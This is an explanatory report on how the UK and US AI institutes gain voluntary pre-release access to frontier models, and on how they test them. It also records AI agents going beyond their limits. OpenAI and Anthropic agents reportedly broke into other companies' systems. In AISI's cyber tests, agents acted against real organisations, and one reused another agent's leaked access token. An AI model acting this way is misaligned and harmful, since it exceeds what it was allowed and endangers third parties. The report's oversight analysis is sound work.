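# Voluntary Pre-Release Access to AI Models for the UK and US Institutes as a Substitute for Legal Reporting Duties

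## Who are the two institutes, and what did voluntary access replace?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Some of this testing happens before a model's public release, because developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree to it. Neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model. From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States also legally required developers to report to the government about their largest models. Britain has never had such a requirement.

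### The British institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. Sunak announced a permanent institute on 26 October, the Technology Secretary told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). The government published the institute's remit a week later, on the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

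The UK institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Ministers gave two reasons why a state body should do this. First, most evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) were taking place inside the companies, and no outsider could verify the results. Second, tests that touch on national security need secret knowledge, which companies mostly lack. An examiner has to know how a weapon works to judge whether a chatbot's advice on it would work.

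According to the same paper, the institute would not be a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would have no responsibility for decisions to release one. Its work would also "depend on access to frontier AI systems". Leading companies had pledged "priority access" to the taskforce earlier in 2023, but the government wrote only that it would seek the same for the institute.

AISI was founded as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the new word better reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. This narrowed the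 institute's scope, since one of its four areas of testing in 2023 had included bias and effects on democracy. The others were misuse, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Ministers also told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Anyone can download an open model and test it without permission, but a closed one stays on the developer's computers.

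In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government broke up the science and technology department and moved the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AISI has more than a hundred technical experts and now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Neither its new name nor the move gave it the power to demand access to a model.

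### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* explained the new bodies in Britain, America and Singapore as a response to the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to control early in its development, when nobody knows enough about its effects to control it well. A government that tests models early tries to learn about their effects while it can still act on what it learns.

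Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name. FedScoop judged that its main role stayed largely the same, though, and NIST (2025) confirmed that the center would remain within the agency as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing.

The center's name has since changed again. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, federal agencies are adopting the term "Super Intelligence" in place of AI. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer revised in November 2026, cites the order as the reason for NASA's change of wording. NIST also adopted the term, and by 24 November, when the center published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is the same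 body, and NIST's website still carries many of its model assessments under the older name, CAISI.

CAISI's present mandate appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI is to make "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including whether a rival state has hidden a backdoor in them. Nothing in the mandate lets it compel a company to do anything. CAISI also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments, a duty that AISI's mission doesn't include. If another country proposed to make American developers report to it, CAISI might well argue the developers' side.

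### Access and reporting

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its release to customers or the public. A reporting duty legally requires a developer to tell a government specified facts by a specified time, with a penalty for failing to do so. With access, a government can examine the model itself instead of relying on what the developer reports.

Reporting duties and voluntary access have different weaknesses. Under a reporting duty, a developer can report only what its own staff have measured, and a government without its own testers has to trust those figures. Government testers with voluntary access may find an ability that the developer missed, but they see only the models the developer offers, when it chooses to offer them. For example, a company might train a powerful model purely for its own research. A reporting duty that applies to training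 would cover that model from the start, but testers would learn of it only if the company invited them in.

Other states have a stake in this because a model that suddenly becomes good at finding software flaws endangers their hospitals and banks even if they had no part in building it. Even a few weeks' notice gives defenders time to repair the flaws, but that notice may be getting shorter. In November 2026, Burnham read a parliamentary committee a letter from AISI warning that companies now use AI to build their next models, with signs that this speeds development, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

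### What companies promised at Bletchley Park

The best-known early statement on government testing dates from 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the session's participants as ten countries, the European Union, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

The document is a chair's statement, the host's summary of a meeting, and its wording is noncommittal throughout. The companies "recognised the importance" of working with governments to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment, and that developers are responsible for doing their own safety testing. The companies and governments expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice.

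No company committed to handing over any particular model. The statement does not set a minimum testing period, describe what testers should be able to see, or include any promise to delay a release if the tests go badly. It also sets no consequence for a company that declines to take part. The governments were almost as vague about their own role, saying they would "plan to" share results with other countries where a model was due for deployment, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

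The statement also created a difficulty for Britain, because it gave each government a role in seeing that external tests happen for models developed within its own country. Most of the companies present were American, so on a literal reading the US government was responsible for the testing of their models. Countries where a model is only used kept their general responsibility to protect their citizens, but this did not give them a right to examine the model. In a press release, the UK government presented the outcome as a move away from leaving responsibility for safety "solely with the companies". That fairly describes what governments wanted to do, but it makes the companies' commitments sound firmer than they were.

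### The American reporting duty

Three days before the Bletchley statement, President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110. In section 4.2 (available from GovInfo), he directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large, general-purpose model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

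Such a company had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers. It had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief would need to run a copy) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which staff or contractors try to bring out harmful behaviour. Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, the results had to include anything the company had found on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and a model's ability to copy itself.

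The duty applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Until the Commerce Department set its own figure, the threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' existence, location and total computing power. Running at full theoretical speed, a cluster at that limit would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the main training threshold. At 40% of that speed, it would take about a month.

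Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, since two models trained with the same amount can differ a lot in what they can do. But a developer can estimate how much a model will need before training begins, so the reporting duty could apply months before there was a model to test.

The order relied for its legal force on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for the sake of national defence. The Mercatus Center, a critic of the order, drew attention to that choice. According to a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Because the order relied on this Act, officials had to justify the reports as a study of the defence industry. They therefore wrote at length about whether military suppliers could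 rely on these models and whether enemies could turn them into weapons.

The Commerce Department used the power on 26 January 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The draft rule, published that September, would have made this reporting permanent. Each quarter, companies would have reported their activities that quarter and their plans for the next six months. A company that dropped below the threshold would still have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. The government would have kept the reported information confidential. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the bureau never issued a final rule.

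President Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (the US Code note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* gives the exact provision). Trump called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and hostile to innovation, CIO Dive reported. So the American duty that voluntary access "replaced" was new and incomplete. It had produced a draft and a compulsory survey, but the survey answers were confidential, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much the government learned.

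Voluntary access began while the reporting duty was still in force. In 2024, before the order was revoked, the American institute signed its first agreements with developers and carried out its joint pre-deployment test with AISI, which appears in NIST's news list. For a few months, the government could compel companies to hand over their own results and could also run its own tests where a developer agreed. The revocation ended only the power to compel.

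The US government has since resumed seeking early knowledge of new models. CIO Dive described Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, as a "striking about-face" and attributed it to the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. But the order sets up a voluntary framework for dealing with developers before release, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise found that the order's cybersecurity provisions stop short of licensing or preclearance. CAISI signed further agreements in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The federal duty to report has not returned, though the European Union and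 some US states have reporting laws.

### Britain's missing law

Britain had no legal reporting duty to revoke. The Sunak government expected AISI's findings to inform later regulation, and Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. By early December 2026, Parliament had passed no such law. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and even on which risks they should address. Voluntary access has meanwhile taken the place of the law ministers once intended, but only as far as companies allow.

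The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the emphasis on expertise a few days later. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone". Narayan's example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state had nobody capable of enforcing them until it appointed inspectors, four at first. This is a good argument for building up AISI, since a reporting duty is of little use to officials who cannot understand the reports. It is a weaker argument for going without a duty, because the Factory Act of 1833 also gave the inspectors a right to enter a working mill whether or not the owner agreed, and AISI has no equivalent right.

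## What have developers agreed to give, and what binds them?

CAISI has announced agreements with five developers: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. AISI has its own partnerships. The public knows these arrangements mainly through short announcements, which describe what the two sides hope to do together but omit basic terms, such as how long an agreement lasts and what happens if one side stops cooperating. In 2026 the US government added a framework for models with strong hacking abilities, and then an accord on how companies check their own models. A developer that declines any of these faces no known legal penalty.

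### The 2024 memoranda

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements of this kind with the US government in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The companies and the institute would also jointly research how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks.

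The announcement doesn't define "major", so it's unclear whether an upgrade to an existing model would count, or who would decide. It also sets no minimum period for testing, so access the day before a launch would fit the description as well as access two months before. A framework for receiving models is weaker than a promise to hand over every one, because the two sides may still have to agree on the terms of each test.

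In return, the US institute planned to work closely with the UK's AISI to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. This feedback has some value to a developer because the government has secret knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks. The arrangement also gave Britain a part in testing American models, though only for as long as the US institute wanted its help. NIST didn't mention any payment, or any government approval that a company could show its customers.

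The Congressional Research Service later pointed out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. CAISI announced the next group twenty months after these agreements.

### Renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, reports that the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson confirming that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". So these two agreements are still memoranda, but neither source gives the renegotiation date or the changed terms.

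The agreements were renegotiated because the government had new priorities. A later administration could presumably ask for other changes, or lose interest in testing altogether, without going to Congress.

The May announcement describes what developers provide in more detail than the 2024 one. Under the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI can evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward and carry out related research. Developers "frequently" give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop users from using dangerous abilities. This helps because a tester with only the ordinary version may learn that a model refuses to write an attack program, but not whether it could. However, "frequently" describes what developers have tended to do and doesn't establish that they must do it for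 the next model.

Staff from other parts of government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials that CAISI convenes from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can presumably use secret material that they couldn't send to a company's ordinary offices. NIST added that the agreements are flexible enough to allow quick responses as AI advances. This flexibility is sensible in a field that changes every few months, but it probably also means that the agreements contain fewer fixed obligations.

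CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, including some of state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased, which confirms that developers sometimes hand over models the public cannot use. NIST's total is not a count of pre-release tests, because it also covers assessments made after release. It may also include foreign models that CAISI could test without an agreement, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

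The companies again receive mostly information. NIST wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer decides whether to fix any serious weakness CAISI finds. Nothing in the announcement would let CAISI delay a release. The announcement also does not mention AISI, whose role in giving feedback was included in the 2024 announcement. The two institutes may well have continued to work together nonetheless.

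In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft describes developing shared datasets, methods and workflows with CAISI for assessing risks in advanced AI, and building on its own tools for detecting tampered models. Much of this is joint research into how to test, which benefits a company whether or not CAISI finds a fault in its products.

### Britain's partnerships

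Microsoft reached an agreement with AISI at the same time. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* names three subjects: methods for evaluating high-risk abilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and "societal resilience", which here means studying how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. The announcement calls for "two-way collaboration" between governments and companies. It contains no terms of access and doesn't list models, specify a period of access before release or mention versions without safeguards.

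The American announcement about Microsoft refers to pre-deployment evaluations, while the British one refers to research on how to evaluate. This doesn't prove that AISI has less access to Microsoft's models, because AISI and Microsoft may have agreed on access privately or may arrange it one model at a time.

AISI also works with other leading developers. The lawyers Levi and colleagues describe its pre-deployment testing as voluntary for now, yet as a "more institutionalized" government role than the American framework of June 2026. That seems a fair description of the institute's standing and experience, but these don't make the legal basis for testing any firmer. Companies' 2023 pledge of "priority access" to Britain's taskforce was a political promise, and the Microsoft announcement does not replace it with anything a minister could enforce.

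### What a memorandum binds

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, and lawyers usually choose that title for a document that neither side can enforce in court. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the 2024 memoranda as "non-legally binding", but that is a reporter's interpretation. A court would look at the wording, not just the title, to see whether the parties meant to be bound. Some memoranda are mostly statements of intention but contain a few binding clauses, typically on confidentiality.

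One firmer alternative is the cooperative research agreement, a contract that American federal laboratories often use when working with companies. It can settle who owns any inventions and how each side must protect the other's secrets. NIST calls the May 2026 documents "agreements", and UK AISI calls its arrangement with Microsoft a "partnership", but neither word identifies a legal form.

The legal form of an agreement may matter less than it seems. Even an enforceable contract would oblige a developer to hand over a model only if it specified that model, or a class of models that included it, and set a time for delivery. If a contract merely committed the two sides to collaborate on evaluations, a judge would have little to enforce.

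None of the announcements mentions a fixed term, a notice period or a way to end the agreement. If the memoranda are non-binding, as Jackson reported, either side can leave at any time. A developer could also stay in the agreement but not offer its next model. Outsiders would find this harder to notice than a formal withdrawal, because the partnership would still formally exist. In either case, the institute would have no known remedy, such as a fine or a court order to deliver the model. It could complain publicly or privately, and a company might care about that because of its reputation or its other dealings with government.

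The announcements don't set out confidentiality terms either, but some must exist, because a developer would hardly send an unreleased model with its safeguards removed to people who were free to talk about it. Classified testing also brings in the government's own secrecy rules. If any clauses in these documents are binding, they are most likely the ones that protect the developer's secrets. An institute might then be legally required to keep a model confidential even though the developer provided it voluntarily.

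### Executive Order 14409, section 3

Axios noted that the day before the May announcement, the press reported that the White House was considering government clearance of new models before release. President Trump instead chose a voluntary arrangement in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers access to models.

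Its opening words assign the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) within the Department of War, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within Homeland Security. Their 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among others. CAISI, which holds the existing agreements with developers, therefore has at most a supporting role.

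**Clause (a)** requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director (who heads ONCD, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy), the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. NIST isn't on this list. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of seeing its own model's results.

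The law firm Ropes & Gray highlighted the choice of the NSA, an intelligence agency, over a civilian body. The firm noted that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them, and the public cannot comment on them as it usually can on a federal standard. A foreign developer might also hesitate to submit its model to an American agency that intercepts communications.

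Unlike the computing threshold in President Biden's revoked order, the framework's threshold cannot apply before training begins, because nobody can measure a model's hacking ability until it is at least partly trained. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could otherwise tune a model to score just under the threshold, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears. But secrecy also means that a company acting in good faith has to guess whether the framework applies to it.

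The clause covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The government could learn about that model before release only through CAISI's agreements or from the company itself.

Clause (b) requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. Developers could also give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. These are organisations that receive a model early, for example to secure their own software against it.

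The developer has to take the first step. The order doesn't require companies to notify the NSA when they begin training a model, or when their own tests show that it can break into networks. But a developer can approach the government during development, rather than waiting for a test just before launch.

The 30 days count back from release to the trusted partners, which may come some time before release to the public. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and software firms on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the framework would allow the government access from 1 September. But 30 days is the maximum, so access from 28 September would also fit the clause's wording. The limit reassures developers that a review won't drag on, but it doesn't guarantee testers enough time. The Congressional Research Service said one possible gap in the scheme was that a review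 could be too short to identify the risks.

Access comes with conditions that protect the developer. The order refers to confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and rogue insiders but leaves the details open, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to study the terms before opting in. That caution is understandable, since the Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Anyone who stole a covered frontier model from a government computer would have a very good hacking tool that its developer had not yet released.

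Officials choose trusted partners jointly with the company, so they have some influence over who receives a model, in addition to knowing what it can do. The purpose stated in the order is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might use covered models. But there are no criteria for selecting partners, and no rule for when the company and the government disagree. Ropes & Gray also saw a commercial problem, since a firm that gets the most capable models early has an advantage over competitors that must wait.

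Clause (c) bars officials from reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The bar covers both the development and the release of a model. Section 3 would therefore not support an NSA official who told a company that it could not launch without approval.

The bar governs only how section 3 is interpreted. It does not restrict Congress or cancel powers the government holds under other laws, and section 5 of the order preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used one such power, export controls, against two Anthropic models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

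Section 5 also contains a standard sentence saying that the order gives no one a right enforceable in court against the United States. If officials kept a model for 40 days, or steered early access towards a company's rival, the developer could not sue under the order. It would need another law or a separate agreement, such as a signed nondisclosure contract. The order instructs federal agencies, which the president can direct, and places no obligation on developers. Levi and colleagues confirmed that it sets no penalty for staying out, though they thought a company that did so might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts.

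### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said that the agencies had completed the framework by its deadline and had begun talks on next steps (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The government did not publish it. On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other organisations, from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, were still asking Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

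Anyone outside the process therefore has to work from the June order, which outlines the framework but leaves open whether developers that join must submit their models. "Voluntary" in the order describes the decision to take part. A developer that joins might sign a contract to submit every model it thinks could pass the threshold, or it might sign nothing and decide each time. A developer that signed such a contract would have something close to a reporting duty, though one it had chosen and could perhaps give up.

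The order also doesn't mention CAISI's agreements, so it's unclear how the framework fits with them. A developer with a strong new model might send it to the NSA's process to test its hacking ability and to CAISI to test its knowledge of biology and chemistry, with two sets of terms and two groups of testers. Officials can coordinate through NIST, which is a consulted party, but nothing in section 3 makes one test count for the other.

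### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that it is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and in the accord the six companies agreed to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

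The fullest account of the terms is Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
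- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

In some ways this covers more than the government's access does. It applies during training, when CAISI may have nothing ready to test, and it includes biological and chemical risks that fall outside Executive Order 14409. But the auditor's job is to assess a company's controls. An auditor could find that a company monitors its models carefully even if the auditor never independently measured how well any of them can hack.

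The accord's signatories also differ from the companies on CAISI's list. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but is not one of the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but do not appear in CAISI's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026.

The September text gave no dates, but the White House published some after a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

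These steps are modest but checkable. A company can meet the auditor deadline by appointing one, and Stan noted that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The phrase "minimum internal standards" doesn't specify whether the six will share a standard or each write their own. But they agreed in September to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, so a shared standard may come later.

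The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. Mascellino reported that Trump told reporters it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. The accord provides for no consequences if a company misses the December deadline, though doing so would embarrass the company and annoy the White House.

### Must a developer disclose a dangerous ability?

The public terms of the access agreements, the order and the accord do not oblige a developer to tell the British or American government what a model can do.

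Suppose a company's engineers discover that a model in training can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs most hospital networks. If the company has an agreement with CAISI, it may offer the model for testing before release, but the testers could miss the ability, and the announcements include no duty to pass on what the engineers already know. Under the June order, the company can choose whether to ask the NSA if the model passes the threshold. In Britain it can tell AISI, but no published term requires it to.

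Officials can ask the question directly. The Congressional Research Service expected that companies in the federal framework would face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results. A company could decline to answer, unless it had signed an unpublished agreement to do so, but knowingly making a false statement to federal officials about a matter material to their work is a crime.

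The accord comes closest to requiring a company to report the discovery to anyone. If the company follows it, the monitoring should detect the new ability during training, and the board committee should receive a report. As Mascellino describes it, the accord does not require a report to the government. Its signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. If Congress enacted them unchanged, a company would be legally required to inform its own directors about a dangerous model, but not CAISI.

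## How does a government test a model before release?

No published term requires a developer to disclose a dangerous ability, so the institutes depend heavily on what they find themselves. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, explains how it looks for such abilities. AISI called parts of the method a pilot, so some details have probably changed since.

### Notice and preparation

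An evaluation begins when a developer tells AISI that a new model is coming. AISI looks for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and treats the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide.

Developers often give notice shortly before launch, so AISI does much of the work in advance. Staff write down the harm they are worried about, the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and reviewers approve all of this before anyone uses the model. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, saves time and makes it harder to pick a flattering or alarming measure after seeing the results. The final prompts are not fixed in advance, since testers have to adapt them to the model.

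AISI also wants regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers, before and during the evaluation. These testers can explain what the model is good at, how to get its best performance, which safeguards the company plans to use and the results of its internal tests.

### What the developer hands over

The developer decides when testing starts, which version of the model testers receive, which safeguards they can switch off and which internal results they see. AISI decides which tests to run, how to elicit the model's capabilities and how to score the results.

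The version a government tests may differ from the one customers later use. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the final one. This would give testers more time, but AISI conceded that nobody yet knows how to define "similar enough".

To evaluate a model well, AISI asked for both the version due for release and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. It also wanted to turn other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples.

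Each kind of access lets testers answer a different question, but it also creates a security risk for the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the defence think tank RUSI, divides access into three levels. With black-box access, testers see only the model's answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information and perhaps fine-tuning, while white-box access gives testers everything, including the weights and training data. The study also rates the risks of each type of access, and the table below applies those ratings to the types most relevant here.

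| What testers get | What they can find out | Main security risks, based on Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What will the model do for a normal user? | High risk of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards); medium risk that someone uses the answers to train a copy |
| A model with reduced safeguards | What could it do if the safeguards failed? | No separate rating, but anyone who stole a tester's password would get a model that rarely refuses |
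| Visible reasoning | How did it reach its answer, and did it realise it was in a test? | Rated together with ordinary queries, though full reasoning probably makes copying easier |
| Details of the safeguards | Where are the weak points? | Medium risk of jailbreaks and accidental leaks |
| Fine-tuning | Could a determined user train the refusals away, or improve a dangerous skill? | High risk of tampering, jailbreaks and harmful use |
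| Internal documents | Do the developer's own results agree with the testers' results? | High risk of accidental leaks; details of training could also help a rival rebuild the model |

These ratings are only a guide for AISI and CAISI. Hurel and colleagues studied access for private testers and independent researchers, but not for government regulators. They described their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Google supported the project.

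A biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its new model, illustrates why reduced safeguards matter. The test had 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how for making a biological threat, and OpenAI set its warning line at 80%. Astra scored 63% but refused many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. So an outsider with only the ordinary version couldn't have told whether Astra was above or below the line.

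Details of the safeguards also help testers. OpenAI told four private testing organisations which stage of its defences had blocked each attempt. Without this information, a tester may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, and the two can have quite different weaknesses.

AISI's list doesn't include the model's weights. Hurel and colleagues thought white-box access probably gives the most accurate picture of a model's risks, but they also rated the risk of theft as high. Developers are understandably reluctant to grant white-box access.

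### Secure handling

AISI restricts each evaluation to a named list of staff who need to be involved. It uses one code name for the company and another for the exercise, so colleagues outside the team don't learn which model is coming. Specialists regularly try to break into AISI's systems to find weaknesses. Hurel and colleagues also recommended passwords that expire automatically, security checks on testers, and sealed computing environments that stop anyone exporting the weights.

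AISI wants developers to guarantee that they won't log its tests, presumably because a company that kept the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident. For a closed model, only the developer can give that guarantee.

A model can also cause a security problem during testing. AISI runs its cyber tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents working on two of its challenges took action against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 such instances across 122 attempts, according to its technical report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. OpenAI noted that nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. In one case, its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an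 access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

AISI announced security changes to its evaluations on 1 October. The incident might well make developers more careful about handing over a strong hacking model without safeguards, even though a government has the most reason to test that kind of model.

### Choosing tests and bringing out ability

AISI's 2024 plan had three tiers of testing:

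- **Light** tests are automatic. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report.
- **Standard** tests take another one to two weeks. Staff write prompts by hand, try new attacks and look closely at individual successes and failures.
- **Elevated** tests can take several weeks. They involve experts working with the model at length, and sometimes experiments with human volunteers.

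A worrying result in one tier of testing leads to the next. This uses staff efficiently, but it takes time. If the light and standard tiers each took two weeks, the 30-day limit in the American framework of June 2026 would leave only two days for the most thorough tests.

Elicitation can greatly affect the result. Testers rewrite prompts, adjust the model's settings, fine-tune it and try to get past its safeguards. They also build "scaffolding", software that lets the model use tools, manage files or check its own work. AISI practises on one set of tasks and scores the model on another to avoid exaggerating the model's ability.

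Test results also depend on how much computing time a model gets. Models read and write in tokens, which are roughly pieces of words, and testers usually limit how many a model can use. In AISI's attack simulations, the performance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A real attacker with more money could go further. AISI said in 2024 that it was a long way from claiming that its tests showed the most a model could do.

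### The main kinds of test

Many **cyber** tests are "capture the flag" exercises. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a vulnerable computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. Testers measure how often the model succeeds at a given level of difficulty. A cyber range is more realistic because the model has to work its way through a simulated network. Testers count how many steps it completes.

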